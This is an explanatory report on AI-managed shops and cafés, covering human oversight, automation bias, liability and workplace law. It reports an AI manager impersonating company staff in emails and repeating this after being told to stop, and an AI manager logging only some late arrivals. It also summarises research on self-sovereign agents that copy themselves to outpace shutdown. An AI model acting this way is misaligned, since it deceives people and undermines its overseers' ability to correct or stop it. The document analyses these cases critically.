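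With after-the-fact review, the AI agent acts at once and a person looks at the decision later. Andon Labs' staff used it to reverse Luna's decision to let an employee work every day in May. It suits decisions that take effect slowly, such as next week's rota, which a person can still correct on Friday. A person can't do much about an insulting message once a barista has read it.

If there are too many decisions to review, a supervisor can check a sample. Random sampling gives a fair estimate of how often the AI agent is wrong, which is useful even if most errors get through. A supervisor who looks only at odd cases catches more errors per hour but learns little about the other decisions.

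With intervention on alarm, the AI agent works alone until something triggers a warning, such as an unusually large payment or a complaint from a worker. Andon Labs describes its policy this way. Management steps in only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynet, and the lab designed its oversight to show what Luna could do rather than to steer it. In practice, Andon Labs has intervened more than that. Being patient with a late employee is neither illegal nor unethical, and Petersson told reporters that he didn't think the dismissal was illegal or unethical. Staff seem to have intervened because the shop kept opening late, which is a good reason but not one the stated policy covers.

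Knowing when to step in is hard even for someone watching closely. *Welcome Aboard* (2026), an episode of the podcast Shell Game, follows HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by AI agents, as it hires a human contractor, Julia, to run its social media. The founder, Evan Ratliff, watches from behind the scenes and worries about when to intervene and how much. If he steps in early, he won't find out whether the agents can manage her, but while he waits, Julia has to put up with the results.

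All these methods work much better for things an AI agent does than for things it fails to do. Luna never proposed a warning on its own, so there was nothing to approve, review or sample. Goryachev suggests a regular report listing every rule that nobody has enforced over some period, which would show if a lateness rule had led to no warnings. This is a good idea and easy to set up, but it needs an independent record of arrivals, because Luna had logged only 6 of the 17 late ones. A lock that recorded when somebody opened the shop each morning could provide this.

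### What a supervisor needs

A person with the title of supervisor may be unable to change anything. To influence decisions, the supervisor needs information, time, competence and authority, and must be able to refuse without suffering for it.

A supervisor needs information from a source other than the AI agent's own summary. If Luna had reported six late arrivals and the supervisor had read only that report, the clerk would have seemed to be late about a third as often as was true. At Andon Market, the supervisors knew more than Luna did because they had spoken to the clerk in person. In a chain with hundreds of shops, the person approving dismissals would probably know only what the AI manager had written about the worker.

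Supervisors also need to understand the subject of the decisions they oversee. Andon Labs' staff noticed that working every day in May would break a local rule. Most of the models in the replay didn't mention the rule, even when they refused. Many managers have had little preparation for this work. A 2025 survey, reported in Gilman (2025), found that managers were already using AI to help decide whom to dismiss, but only about a third of them had formal training in how to use it.

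Information and time are of little use to a supervisor who lacks authority. An article in The Conversation describes what happened to a man named Diallo after his previous manager failed to renew his contract on a new computer system. Several automated systems then treated him as dismissed. His managers couldn't explain what had happened and were "powerless to overrule the system", although they knew he was supposed to be at work and presumably had time to act. No AI was involved, and the article suggests that a more intelligent system might have noticed the mistake. But that system would sometimes be wrong too, and his managers would still have needed a way to stop it.

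Saying no can hurt a supervisor even where the rules allow it. Someone whose bonus depends on quick approvals has a reason to approve. Andon Labs advertises organizations without humans in the loop, so each time its staff overrule Luna, the demonstration looks a little less impressive. To their credit, they have overruled it anyway and told reporters. An employee of a larger company with a similar sales pitch might find this harder.

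If any of these conditions is missing, the supervisor may become a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

### How much can one supervisor catch?

An invented example shows how quickly review runs out of capacity. Suppose an AI manager makes 200 decisions a day about shifts, orders and messages, and 2% of them are wrong, which makes 4 errors a day. A supervisor who checks a random quarter of the decisions sees 1 of those errors on average. If the supervisor recognises 60% of the errors they see, they catch an average of 0.6 errors a day, and the other 3.4 go through.

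The supervisor in this example has good reason not to check every decision. At two minutes each, checking 50 decisions takes an hour and 40 minutes. Checking all 200 would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full working day, and would still catch only 2.4 of the 4 errors on average. The business would then be employing a full-time human manager again, in a duller job than before.

Rushing doesn't help much either. If the supervisor reads all 200 decisions in the original hour and 40 minutes, they have 30 seconds for each. Suppose this cuts the share of errors they recognise from 60% to 20%. They then catch 0.8 errors a day instead of 0.6.

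Choosing what to read helps more. Suppose half of the errors are in just 20 of the decisions, those about pay, working hours and discipline. A supervisor who reads only those 20 will see 2 errors and catch 1.2 of them on average. That is twice as many as before, in 40 minutes, and they are probably the errors that matter most to the staff. The supervisor would miss any errors in ordering napkins, but those would do the café little harm.

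Supervisors can also overrule good decisions by mistake. If the supervisor in the original example does this to 5% of the good decisions they look at, they will block about 2.5 good decisions a day while catching 0.6 bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Blocking two sensible orders for oat milk does little harm, and stopping one unfair dismissal could justify blocking many such orders.

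A better model reduces the number of errors that get through. If the AI manager were wrong 1% of the time and nothing else changed, 1.7 errors a day would get through instead of 3.4. Doubling how much the supervisor reads at the old error rate would only reduce the number to 2.8. But with a better model, the supervisor would probably become less alert.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

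Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. A classic demonstration is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students did a simulated flying task in which they all had the same gauges to watch, and some also had a computer aid that was nearly always right. When the aid did not flag an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. Some students also followed the aid's advice when the gauges plainly contradicted it.

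A shop owner could similarly miss a problem because it wasn't in Luna's daily messages. An owner who sees nothing about lateness in them may assume that everybody came in on time. Without Luna, the owner would probably have checked when people arrived.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés with the help of AI recommendations of different quality. The recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

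This doesn't mean operators should buy bad AI. The recruiters had résumés to read and an incentive to use their own judgement, and they could do well without the AI. When an AI manager is much better than its supervisor at a task, accepting its advice is often right, and a supervisor who insists on second-guessing it makes the results worse. But an AI manager can be excellent at finding suppliers and poor at judging applicants, and a supervisor who sees it succeed at the first may trust it too much with the second.

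The invented supervisor's 60% is therefore probably optimistic. They see one error a day on average. If the model improved until they saw one a month, they would spend weeks approving good decisions and could easily approve the bad one too. Airports address a similar problem by occasionally showing baggage screeners images of weapons that aren't there, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how many they miss. An operator could likewise add a few deliberately bad decisions to the queue, as long as the software stopped any that the supervisor approved from being carried out.

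At Andon Labs, over-reliance doesn't seem to have been a problem so far. Luna's mistakes are frequent and often funny, and the staff's job is to look for them. An ordinary shop owner who installs an AI manager to think about the shop less would be at greater risk of relying on it too much.

### Is safety from human oversight a mirage?

Andon Labs writes in its profile on Y Combinator's site that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." The company says it instead applies AI control, a field of research on preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. The profile gives no argument for the claim, but one argument is that people can't read everything, they become less careful when the machine is usually right, and a business that waits for human approval will be slower than a rival that doesn't.

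Employers also seem keen to remove human supervisors. In a survey by the research firm Gartner that Goryachev cites, 27% of 469 chief executives and other senior executives expected their organisations to run mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028. Only 13% expected to still be automating just particular tasks, as they do today. These executives may be wrong, but a company that plans to do without human intervention is unlikely to give its remaining supervisors much time or authority.

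The record of Andon Labs' own shop is the best evidence against the claim that safety from human oversight is an illusion. People there stopped an unlawful work schedule, insisted on a reference for a doubtful applicant, and noticed months of lateness that Luna had let pass. The company also cited human oversight to reassure the public, which would have been odd if that oversight provided no safety at all. In its launch post, as quoted by Fortune, it wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," before adding "For now."

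In a different kind of case, University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a Wikipedia program that caught about 70% of edits identified as vandalism and sometimes overruled human contributors. During its approval process, contributors objected to some of its judgements. The developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways for people to challenge it. Contributors didn't read every decision, but they complained when the bot was wrong about something they knew well, usually because they had written it, and their complaints changed how it treated everyone afterwards.

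A café could copy this fairly cheaply by letting baristas complain to someone at the operator who could change the AI manager's instructions as well as reverse a single decision. A barista with a wrong rota will notice it sooner than any supervisor at head office, without having to check a sample of rotas. Complaints wouldn't catch mistakes that benefit the worker, though. For example, the clerk who was late 17 times had no reason to report that Luna had failed to send a warning.

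So the company's claim is too strong, though a narrower version is probably true. People can't make an AI-run business safe by reviewing everything it does, and the amount to review grows with the business. Software is better suited to enforcing routine limits. A scheduling program that blocks unlawful runs of shifts isn't subject to fatigue, and it would have stopped Luna's mistake without anyone at Andon Labs having to notice it.

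Dismissals are different because they are rare. Andon Market has had one in its first several months. A supervisor could spend a whole day on each, reading the original messages and talking to the worker before hearing the AI manager's view, and the cost would still be trivial compared with the shop's $7,500 monthly rent.

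## Who is responsible when an AI-run business causes harm?

The company behind an AI-run business usually has to pay for any harm the business causes, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and nobody can sue it. Deciding who is to blame is harder, and depends on what each person knew and could control. Someone also has to explain what went wrong and fix it, and they may not be the one who pays or the one at fault.

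### A chatbot's promise

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada shows that a company can explain a chatbot's error and plan to fix it without compensating the customer. In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that they could fly first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada didn't allow this, as stated on another page of the site. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the bot, but Air Canada still wouldn't refund the difference in fare.

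In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Rivers (2024) held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers needn't check one page against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

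Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so they had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. These conditions protect companies from liability for some of what their AI agents say. The vending customer who ordered a Cybertruck for $1 in 2025 would probably have lost such a claim, because nobody could reasonably believe that price. A customer whom Luna promised a refund for two broken mugs would have a much better case.

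As Business Law Today points out, the decision came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also argued its case badly by relying on contract terms it didn't produce, so a company with a clear disclaimer might do better. But the central point, that a company can't deny responsibility for its own software, seems unlikely to change.

### How liability reaches the operator

Any legal claim over what an AI agent does must be brought against a person or a company. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, started from the same premise in its July 2026 final statement on AI harms. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with these harms without a new regime for AI. The statement isn't binding and covers only unintended harm, according to Lavy, Munden and colleagues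 in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*.

If Mona orders bread and nobody pays, the bakery can claim the money from the café's company under the contract. The Taskforce's draft doesn't cover how contracts are formed, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, so the draft doesn't settle what happens when no human wanted the order. The café very probably had to pay for its 6,000 napkins, because the wholesaler received a normal order from a business account and had no reason to doubt it.

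Where there is no contract, the claim is often for negligence, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains. The victim has to show that the operator didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Andon Labs' openness could count against it, because it has published so many of Mona's and Luna's mistakes that it couldn't easily claim to be surprised by another of the same kind.

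Employers are also liable for their staff. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that *vicarious liability* makes one person answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a barista carelessly spills boiling water on a customer, the café pays, even if it trained the barista well. But Mona isn't a person, so on a strict reading there is no second person whose wrong the café must answer for. A customer hurt by Mona's decision would then have to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising its software. If a human manager had carelessly made the same decision, the customer could claim from the company without proving that. It would be odd if a firm could reduce its liability by replacing a manager with a program.

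English law partly avoids this result through non-delegable duties, which a company still owes after it hands the work to someone else. A standard example is an employer's duty to keep its workers safe, so a barista injured while following Mona's instructions might have an easier claim in England than a customer would. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce's final statement covers these duties more fully than the draft did.

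The law of agency fits AI agents poorly. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts, as a literary agent may do for an author. Agents owe their principals loyalty and care, and principals must cover the costs that agents incur within their authority, according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). Mona has no money to pay damages for disloyalty and no costs for a principal to cover. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents aren't agents in this legal sense, although a few scholars would apply more of agency law as the software becomes more autonomous.

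The rules about outsiders are more useful because they depend on what the outsider knows about the agent's authority. If a wholesaler knows that Andon Labs has to approve large purchases but ships a huge order without asking, its claim to be paid will be weaker.

### Suing the software supplier

Most operators will rent their AI from another company, and a victim may want to sue that company too. The main American test of such a claim is Derek Mobley's case against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Mobley alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting any. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

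Workday replied that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Lin held that this can cover a company to which employers have handed a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants. The agent in this theory is Workday, a legal person, so the ruling doesn't conflict with the consensus Kolt describes.

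Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical case. A supplier designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that use it don't know. The employers haven't discriminated intentionally, so if the law doesn't cover the supplier, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought Congress had included agents to prevent this. The example is persuasive because the supplier would clearly be liable if its staff had rejected the same people by hand.

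No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Lin had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which required Mobley to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In the summer of 2026 Workday failed to get rid of the claims under California law or win permission for an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On November 10 it asked Lin to break up the collective and refuse a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on the court filings by Bot Mutiny, a small site.

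Workday argues that its customers decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says applicants describe the same results from the 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. That similarity is weak evidence against the applicants, because the results are rejection and silence, which most job applications lead to anyway. Comparing how often similar applicants got interviews would be more informative, but that may be impossible for age, since Workday says the data the applicants obtained don't include ages.

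A café owner who rented Pion, Andon Labs' platform, and let its AI manager choose the baristas would hand over more of the hiring than Workday says its customers do. If Lin's reasoning stands, Andon Labs could be liable for discrimination at a café it doesn't own. The federal statutes apply only to employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age discrimination, so they wouldn't cover a café with four baristas or, presumably, its software supplier. Some state laws cover smaller employers.

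### Food poisoning at the café

Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer of the Stockholm café got food poisoning. No such case has come up in the news coverage, so the example below is invented.

In a hypothetical case, Mona orders cooked chicken for delivery at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, a time it once chose for a real delivery. The driver finds nobody there and leaves the boxes by the door. A barista arrives shortly before the café opens at 11 and asks Mona whether the chicken is safe. Mona has a delivery notice dated that morning but no information about the temperature, and replies that the chicken is fresh. A customer eats a chicken sandwich and spends three days in hospital.

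| | What they controlled | What they could have known | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barista | Whether to serve the chicken | That the boxes were outside and perhaps warm | Very unlikely to have to pay |
| Operator | Mona's tools and instructions, and the staff's training | That Mona had booked a delivery like this before | Pays the customer |
| Wholesaler | The chicken until delivery, and where the driver left it | That cooked chicken spoils outside a fridge | May owe the operator part of the cost |
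| Google, the model's developer | How Gemini behaves in general | That models can give confident answers without checking, but nothing about this delivery | Hard to sue successfully |

The customer would claim from the company that sold the sandwich, which is Vectorview AB if the café's website is right. They probably wouldn't have to prove carelessness, because European product liability law makes the producer of unsafe food liable for injuries regardless of fault, and a café that makes a sandwich is very likely its producer. Mona's role therefore hardly matters to the customer, though it matters more when the company tries to recover the money from somebody else.

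The café couldn't recover much from the barista. Under Swedish law, an employer is liable for harm its staff cause through carelessness, and an employee owes damages only in exceptional circumstances. Trusting a manager's word about the chicken is unlikely to qualify. The café would have a stronger claim against the wholesaler, whose driver left cold food on a doorstep. The wholesaler could correctly reply that it delivered at the hour the café had asked for, so a court might divide the loss between them.

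A claim against Google would be difficult. New EU rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 count software as a product, so a victim could in principle argue that the model was defective. But Gemini is a general-purpose model, and it was Andon Labs, not Google, that chose to have it answer questions about chicken without a thermometer reading. If Google's own tests had shown that Gemini often called spoiled meat safe and Google had kept quiet about it, Google would deserve a good deal of the blame, and a negligence claim would be much stronger.

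Only the operator can fully explain what happened, because it has Mona's instructions and the record of what Mona did. According to The Northern Voices, Swedish cafés have to register with the authorities before they open, so officials would at least know whom to ask.

### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

Compensating the customer doesn't settle who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody does. On his account, it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can foresee and control what it does. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't fully predict its behaviour, so some of the harm it causes will fall into a responsibility gap, where no person is fairly responsible. According to Krook's summary in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or live with the gap.

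The argument seems to fit Mona well. Nobody at Google or Andon Labs wrote a rule requiring it to vouch for warm chicken, and nobody could have predicted that it would do so that Sunday.

One reply is that people can be to blame for harm without foreseeing the exact event. The owner of an aggressive dog can't tell which visitor it will bite, but is still to blame for leaving the gate open. After the trouble with the eggs, Andon Labs could expect Mona to give bad advice about food eventually, and could have told the baristas not to rely on it. This reply is weaker when an AI agent does something really new.

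Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that responsibility gaps aren't inevitable, because people choose whether to build machines they can't control and whether to release them with nobody answerable. Sven Nyholm suggested in 2018 that many autonomous machines are better seen as working under people who set their goals and can stop them, and that we should hold those people responsible. Nyholm's view fits Luna fairly well, since staff at Andon Labs watch it and have overruled it, but it wouldn't fit a business that nobody checks for months.

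John Danaher argued in 2016 that a narrower responsibility gap exists. Companies can compensate victims, but people also want a wrongdoer punished, and there may be no suitable person to punish. The poisoned customer might receive fair compensation from Vectorview and still feel that nobody was sorry.

For an ordinary AI-run business, the gap in responsibility looks small, because the operator chose to put an unreliable manager in charge and is to blame for any precautions it skipped. It still seems harsh to blame someone for a minor failing, such as forgetting to write a rule about deliveries, as if they had poisoned a customer. But minor failings can cause serious harm without any AI, as when a driver glances at the radio and hits a cyclist.

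### The worker nearest the accident

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the worker absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its owners.

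One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still went to the operators. Another case is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at this because the automation usually did the flying.

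The barista in the chicken example is in a similar position. They earn an hourly wage, didn't choose the delivery time, and asked their manager before serving the food. They would still be easy to blame, and a company that sells AI managers would have a reason to blame them rather than the AI. There is no sign that Andon Labs has treated its staff this way. If anything, it has let Mona take the blame in public.

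By Matthias's test, the barista deserves little blame, because they controlled the last step but lacked the information to judge it. They deserve more if they could feel that the boxes were warm, since anyone who has worked with food would then have reason to throw the chicken away, whatever Mona said. Blame also depends on how risky it was to refuse. Mona gives way to its staff on almost everything, so the barista could have said no without much risk. The same decision would deserve less blame under an AI manager that cut the hours of workers who argued.

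A tasker paid $15 to carry the boxes inside would be worse off, because they wouldn't know when the boxes had arrived and might not have an employer to pay for their mistakes.

A barista who can produce Mona's written message about the chicken has a good answer to anyone who blames them. The instruction is much harder to prove if it came by phone, or if only the operator can open the old messages. Courts can order companies to keep such records, and Krook cites the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for chatbot logs. But an order doesn't help if the operator has already deleted them.

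### Where the gaps are real

Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires taskers to register a company and organise the meetings. Nobody can prosecute the agent, and most serious crimes require intent or something close to it. The user never wanted a crime, the taskers thought they were doing office work, and the developer didn't foresee any of it.

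English law has long had a rule for unwitting helpers. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder and the wife wasn't, because she was an "innocent agent". The rule places the guilt on whoever made the plan. In the pyramid scheme, software made the plan, so there may be no person for the rule to hold guilty.

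Krook examines five scenarios with four parties in each, and finds that a party is clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations and not liable in nine. These counts overstate the problem, because five of the combinations involve the AI agent itself, which can't be liable under current law, and because only one party has to be guilty for someone to answer for a crime. There is still a gap, but it is mostly in punishment, since the people who lost money could sue the user for negligence, which doesn't require intent. Giving an AI agent a bank card and an open-ended goal, then not checking on it for weeks, seems plainly careless.

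Victims can also know who is responsible and still get nothing. The café had already spent most of its small budget by May, and a customer with lasting kidney damage could easily be owed many times what was left. None of the coverage mentions whether the café has liability insurance. Limited companies could always run out of money, and their owners normally don't have to cover the shortfall. But AI agents let one person start many thinly funded businesses at once, and these can cause harm out of proportion to their funds. In the Bottleneck Labs test, one AI agent invoiced strangers for more than 40 times its starting budget.

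An operator based abroad can be as hard to collect from as one with no money. The Stockholm customer is lucky that Vectorview is a Swedish company. If the operator were in a country whose courts don't enforce Swedish judgments, the customer could win the case and never be paid.

The hardest case is an AI agent with no identifiable operator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that earns its own money, rents its own computers and copies itself to new ones. It can survive only if its expected revenue at least covers its running costs and it starts new copies faster than people can shut them down. A program that did both could keep running after its creator lost interest or died. It could also hire people through sites like RentAHuman.

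Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Covering costs still looks difficult, given the losses in Andon Labs' December test of online businesses, but Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needs just one profitable niche. Somebody would still have launched the agent and would often deserve blame, but that person could be hard to find. Krook notes that a tasker might be the only human the police could identify, which would give the police a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. A court that held the tasker responsible for that reason would be making them a moral crumple zone.

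### Possible remedies

A government could require every AI-run business to name a person who is accountable for it. This would be cheap, and customers would know where to send complaints. But operators could pay somebody a small fee to lend their name, and that person would take the blame for decisions they never saw. The rule would do more good if it also required the named person to have access to the records and the power to switch off the AI agent. The company should still pay any compensation for the harm.

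Compulsory insurance would help compensate people harmed by operators that have no money. Many countries already require it for cars, so that an injured cyclist's compensation doesn't depend on the driver's savings. Insurers would also have a reason to check how a business operates, including who takes in deliveries at 5 a.m. But they would struggle to set a price, because there have been so few AI-run businesses and so few claims. Premiums might be high as a result, which would shut down some harmless experiments. Insured operators might also become less careful. These seem like reasons to start with a modest level of cover, but a business that can't afford any is leaving other people to bear its risks.

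Registering AI agents would help victims trace an operator, because each agent would have an identifier linking its actions to a person or company. Krook objects that an agent punished under one identifier could return under another. Criminals presumably wouldn't register at all, so a register would work only if banks, marketplaces and cloud companies refused to serve unregistered agents. Qu and colleagues argue that some agents would still evade these checks by paying in cryptocurrency and moving between countries, so central control would only make them rarer. That is a weak objection, since most laws reduce what they forbid without eliminating it.

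Krook would also make users and taskers strictly liable, meaning even without intent, for risks that are common knowledge. This is reasonable for users, because they choose the goal and can stop the agent, but it looks like a mistake for taskers, who earn the least and know the least. A court deciding afterwards what was common knowledge could easily expect too much of someone whose only task was to carry a box.

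The most radical proposal is to make AI agents legal persons. Companies already have this status, and few people take it to imply that companies have feelings. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited version in which a victim could sue a self-sovereign agent, a court could freeze its funds, and the agent would have to carry insurance or post a bond. The main objection, which they also raise, is that people could let such an agent do the harm and take the liability while they keep the profits. Qu and colleagues would therefore keep the people who enable or profit from the agent liable as well.

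Krook doubts that punishing an AI agent would achieve anything. If a court bans one copy, the user can start another, and banning the whole model would also stop every copy that did nothing wrong. If the agent had money, seizing it would work better, at least as compensation.

Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 went further and proposed to bar AI systems from serving as company officers or managers. These laws stop people from using an AI agent as a liability shield, but they don't help anyone find an operator who is hiding or recover money from one who has none. They may also be easier to get around than they look. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already let software control a company that has no human members, though other lawyers dispute this.

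An AI-run business with a known owner doesn't need legal personhood of its own, because the owner can run it through an ordinary company, which can hold money, buy insurance and be sued.

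## What does the law already require of businesses that use AI managers?

An AI-run business owes its workers almost everything that any other employer does, because employment law puts its duties on the legal employer, regardless of who or what gives the daily orders. Some newer rules specifically cover automated decisions about workers. Several haven't taken effect yet, and others apply only to larger firms or certain kinds of work, so they have changed little at Andon Labs' shop and café so far.

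### The newer rules and their dates

The European Union's AI Act classes many uses of AI in hiring, assessment, promotion, discipline and dismissal as "high-risk", according to Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026). Mona does several of these things. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier moved the date for employment uses to 2 December 2027. This was partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies would follow, according to the European Parliament's timetable briefing, *AI Act*. Andon Café could easily close before the high-risk rules apply to it.

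| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Significant decisions about people that software makes alone | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, transparency duties (EU) | AI systems that talk to people | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for employment (EU) | AI used to hire, assess, promote or dismiss | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | People who work through digital labour platforms | Four of 27 states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 |
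| Civil rights regulations (California) | Discrimination through automated systems, at employers with five or more employees | In force since October 2025 |
| Privacy regulations on automated decisions (California) | Hiring, pay, task and dismissal decisions at larger businesses | Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027 |
| Human Rights Act amendment (Illinois) | AI used in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal | In force since January 2026 |
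| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Tools that score or rank people for hiring or promotion | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Automated decisions law (Colorado) | Important decisions about people, including at work | Due to start on January 1, 2027, in place of a stricter law from 2024 |

### Telling applicants

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. This was probably legal in California. The state's law against undisclosed bots covers online attempts to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way, not phone interviews for jobs. California's privacy regulations will require notice before an automated hiring decision, but mainly from businesses with revenue above roughly $27 million a year or data on very large numbers of people. Andon Labs may well be too small for the requirement to apply.

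California requires everyone on a confidential phone call to consent before anybody records it. If Andon Labs kept recordings of Luna's interviews, it had to tell applicants about the recording, though not that Luna was software.

Luna's approach would have been illegal in Illinois, where employers of any size must give notice when they use AI in hiring decisions. In New York City, an employer that uses a tool to score or rank applicants must publish the results of a recent bias audit and tell applicants at least ten business days in advance. That notice period would delay a manager that makes offers after one phone call. Enforcement in the city has been weak. State auditors reported in December 2025 that the city agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

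The EU rule is stricter than California's. Under the AI Act, a system that talks directly to people must be designed so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. An AI interviewer with a convincing voice that says it is an AI only when asked would break this rule. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments left the rule's start date of 2 August 2026 mostly unchanged. Mona hired the first baristas in the spring, before that date. Grzelczak, the barista who took the advertisement for an April Fools' joke, presumably saw some mention of AI in it.

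An operator can't rely on instructions to the model alone to meet this duty. Mona posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department to get faster replies. After the company told it to stop, it did so again under a different colleague's name, according to PYMNTS. It would be more reliable for the program that sends Mona's emails to add a line that Mona couldn't remove, identifying the sender as an AI.

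From December 2027, the European Commission's *Article 26* will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. Legislators seem to have pictured an existing firm that installs new software. When an AI manager hires a company's first employee, there is nobody to inform beforehand, so the notice would have to come with the job offer.

### Avoiding discrimination

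An employer can't reject job applicants because of their race, sex, religion or disability, even if software makes the decision. Sweden's Discrimination Act applies to employers of any size. The main American federal statutes exempt small firms, but California's law covers employers with five or more employees, and Illinois's covers those with at least one. Andon Labs employs technical staff as well as the clerks, so it very probably meets California's threshold. Under the state's regulations, it must keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, and it can cite any testing for bias in its defence.

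In one kind of American discrimination claim, the worker has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate, and it is hard to say what Luna intends. A disparate impact claim requires only that a practice shuts out a protected group without a good business reason, so it is much easier to apply to software. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but workers can still bring them, and Illinois's rule on AI also covers discriminatory effects.

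Discrimination may be easier to prove with an AI manager than with a human one. Andon Labs could rerun the application from the person with more than 15 previous jobs a hundred times, changing the name or age on the résumé, and compare the results. If an applicant sued, a court might reasonably ask why the company hadn't run this test.

Phone interviews create a more ordinary problem, because an applicant who is deaf or has a stammer may need to answer in writing. Both American and European law generally require employers to make such adjustments, so somebody has to receive the request. Luna would probably agree to it, since it agrees to most things, but the operator should also check that the AI manager doesn't then mark the applicant down for being hard to reach by phone.

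### Employee or contractor?

California presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat someone as a contractor, a business normally has to show that the person works free of its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade in that line of work. The muralist who painted Andon Market's logo easily qualifies as a contractor, because painting murals is outside a gift shop's usual business. A tasker who restocked its shelves probably wouldn't, because restocking is part of running a shop. An owner who replaced the clerks with taskers to avoid paying for quiet hours might find that the taskers were legally employees and were owed back pay.

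The Platform Work Directive creates a similar presumption in the EU. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the platform has to prove that the person is really self-employed. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and that the European Commission estimates one in five of them are wrongly classed as contractors. Simet and Bacciarelli work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for the directive.

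A directive requires states to pass laws, and it generally doesn't bind private companies until those laws are passed. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had passed them by the deadline, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Sweden, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans.

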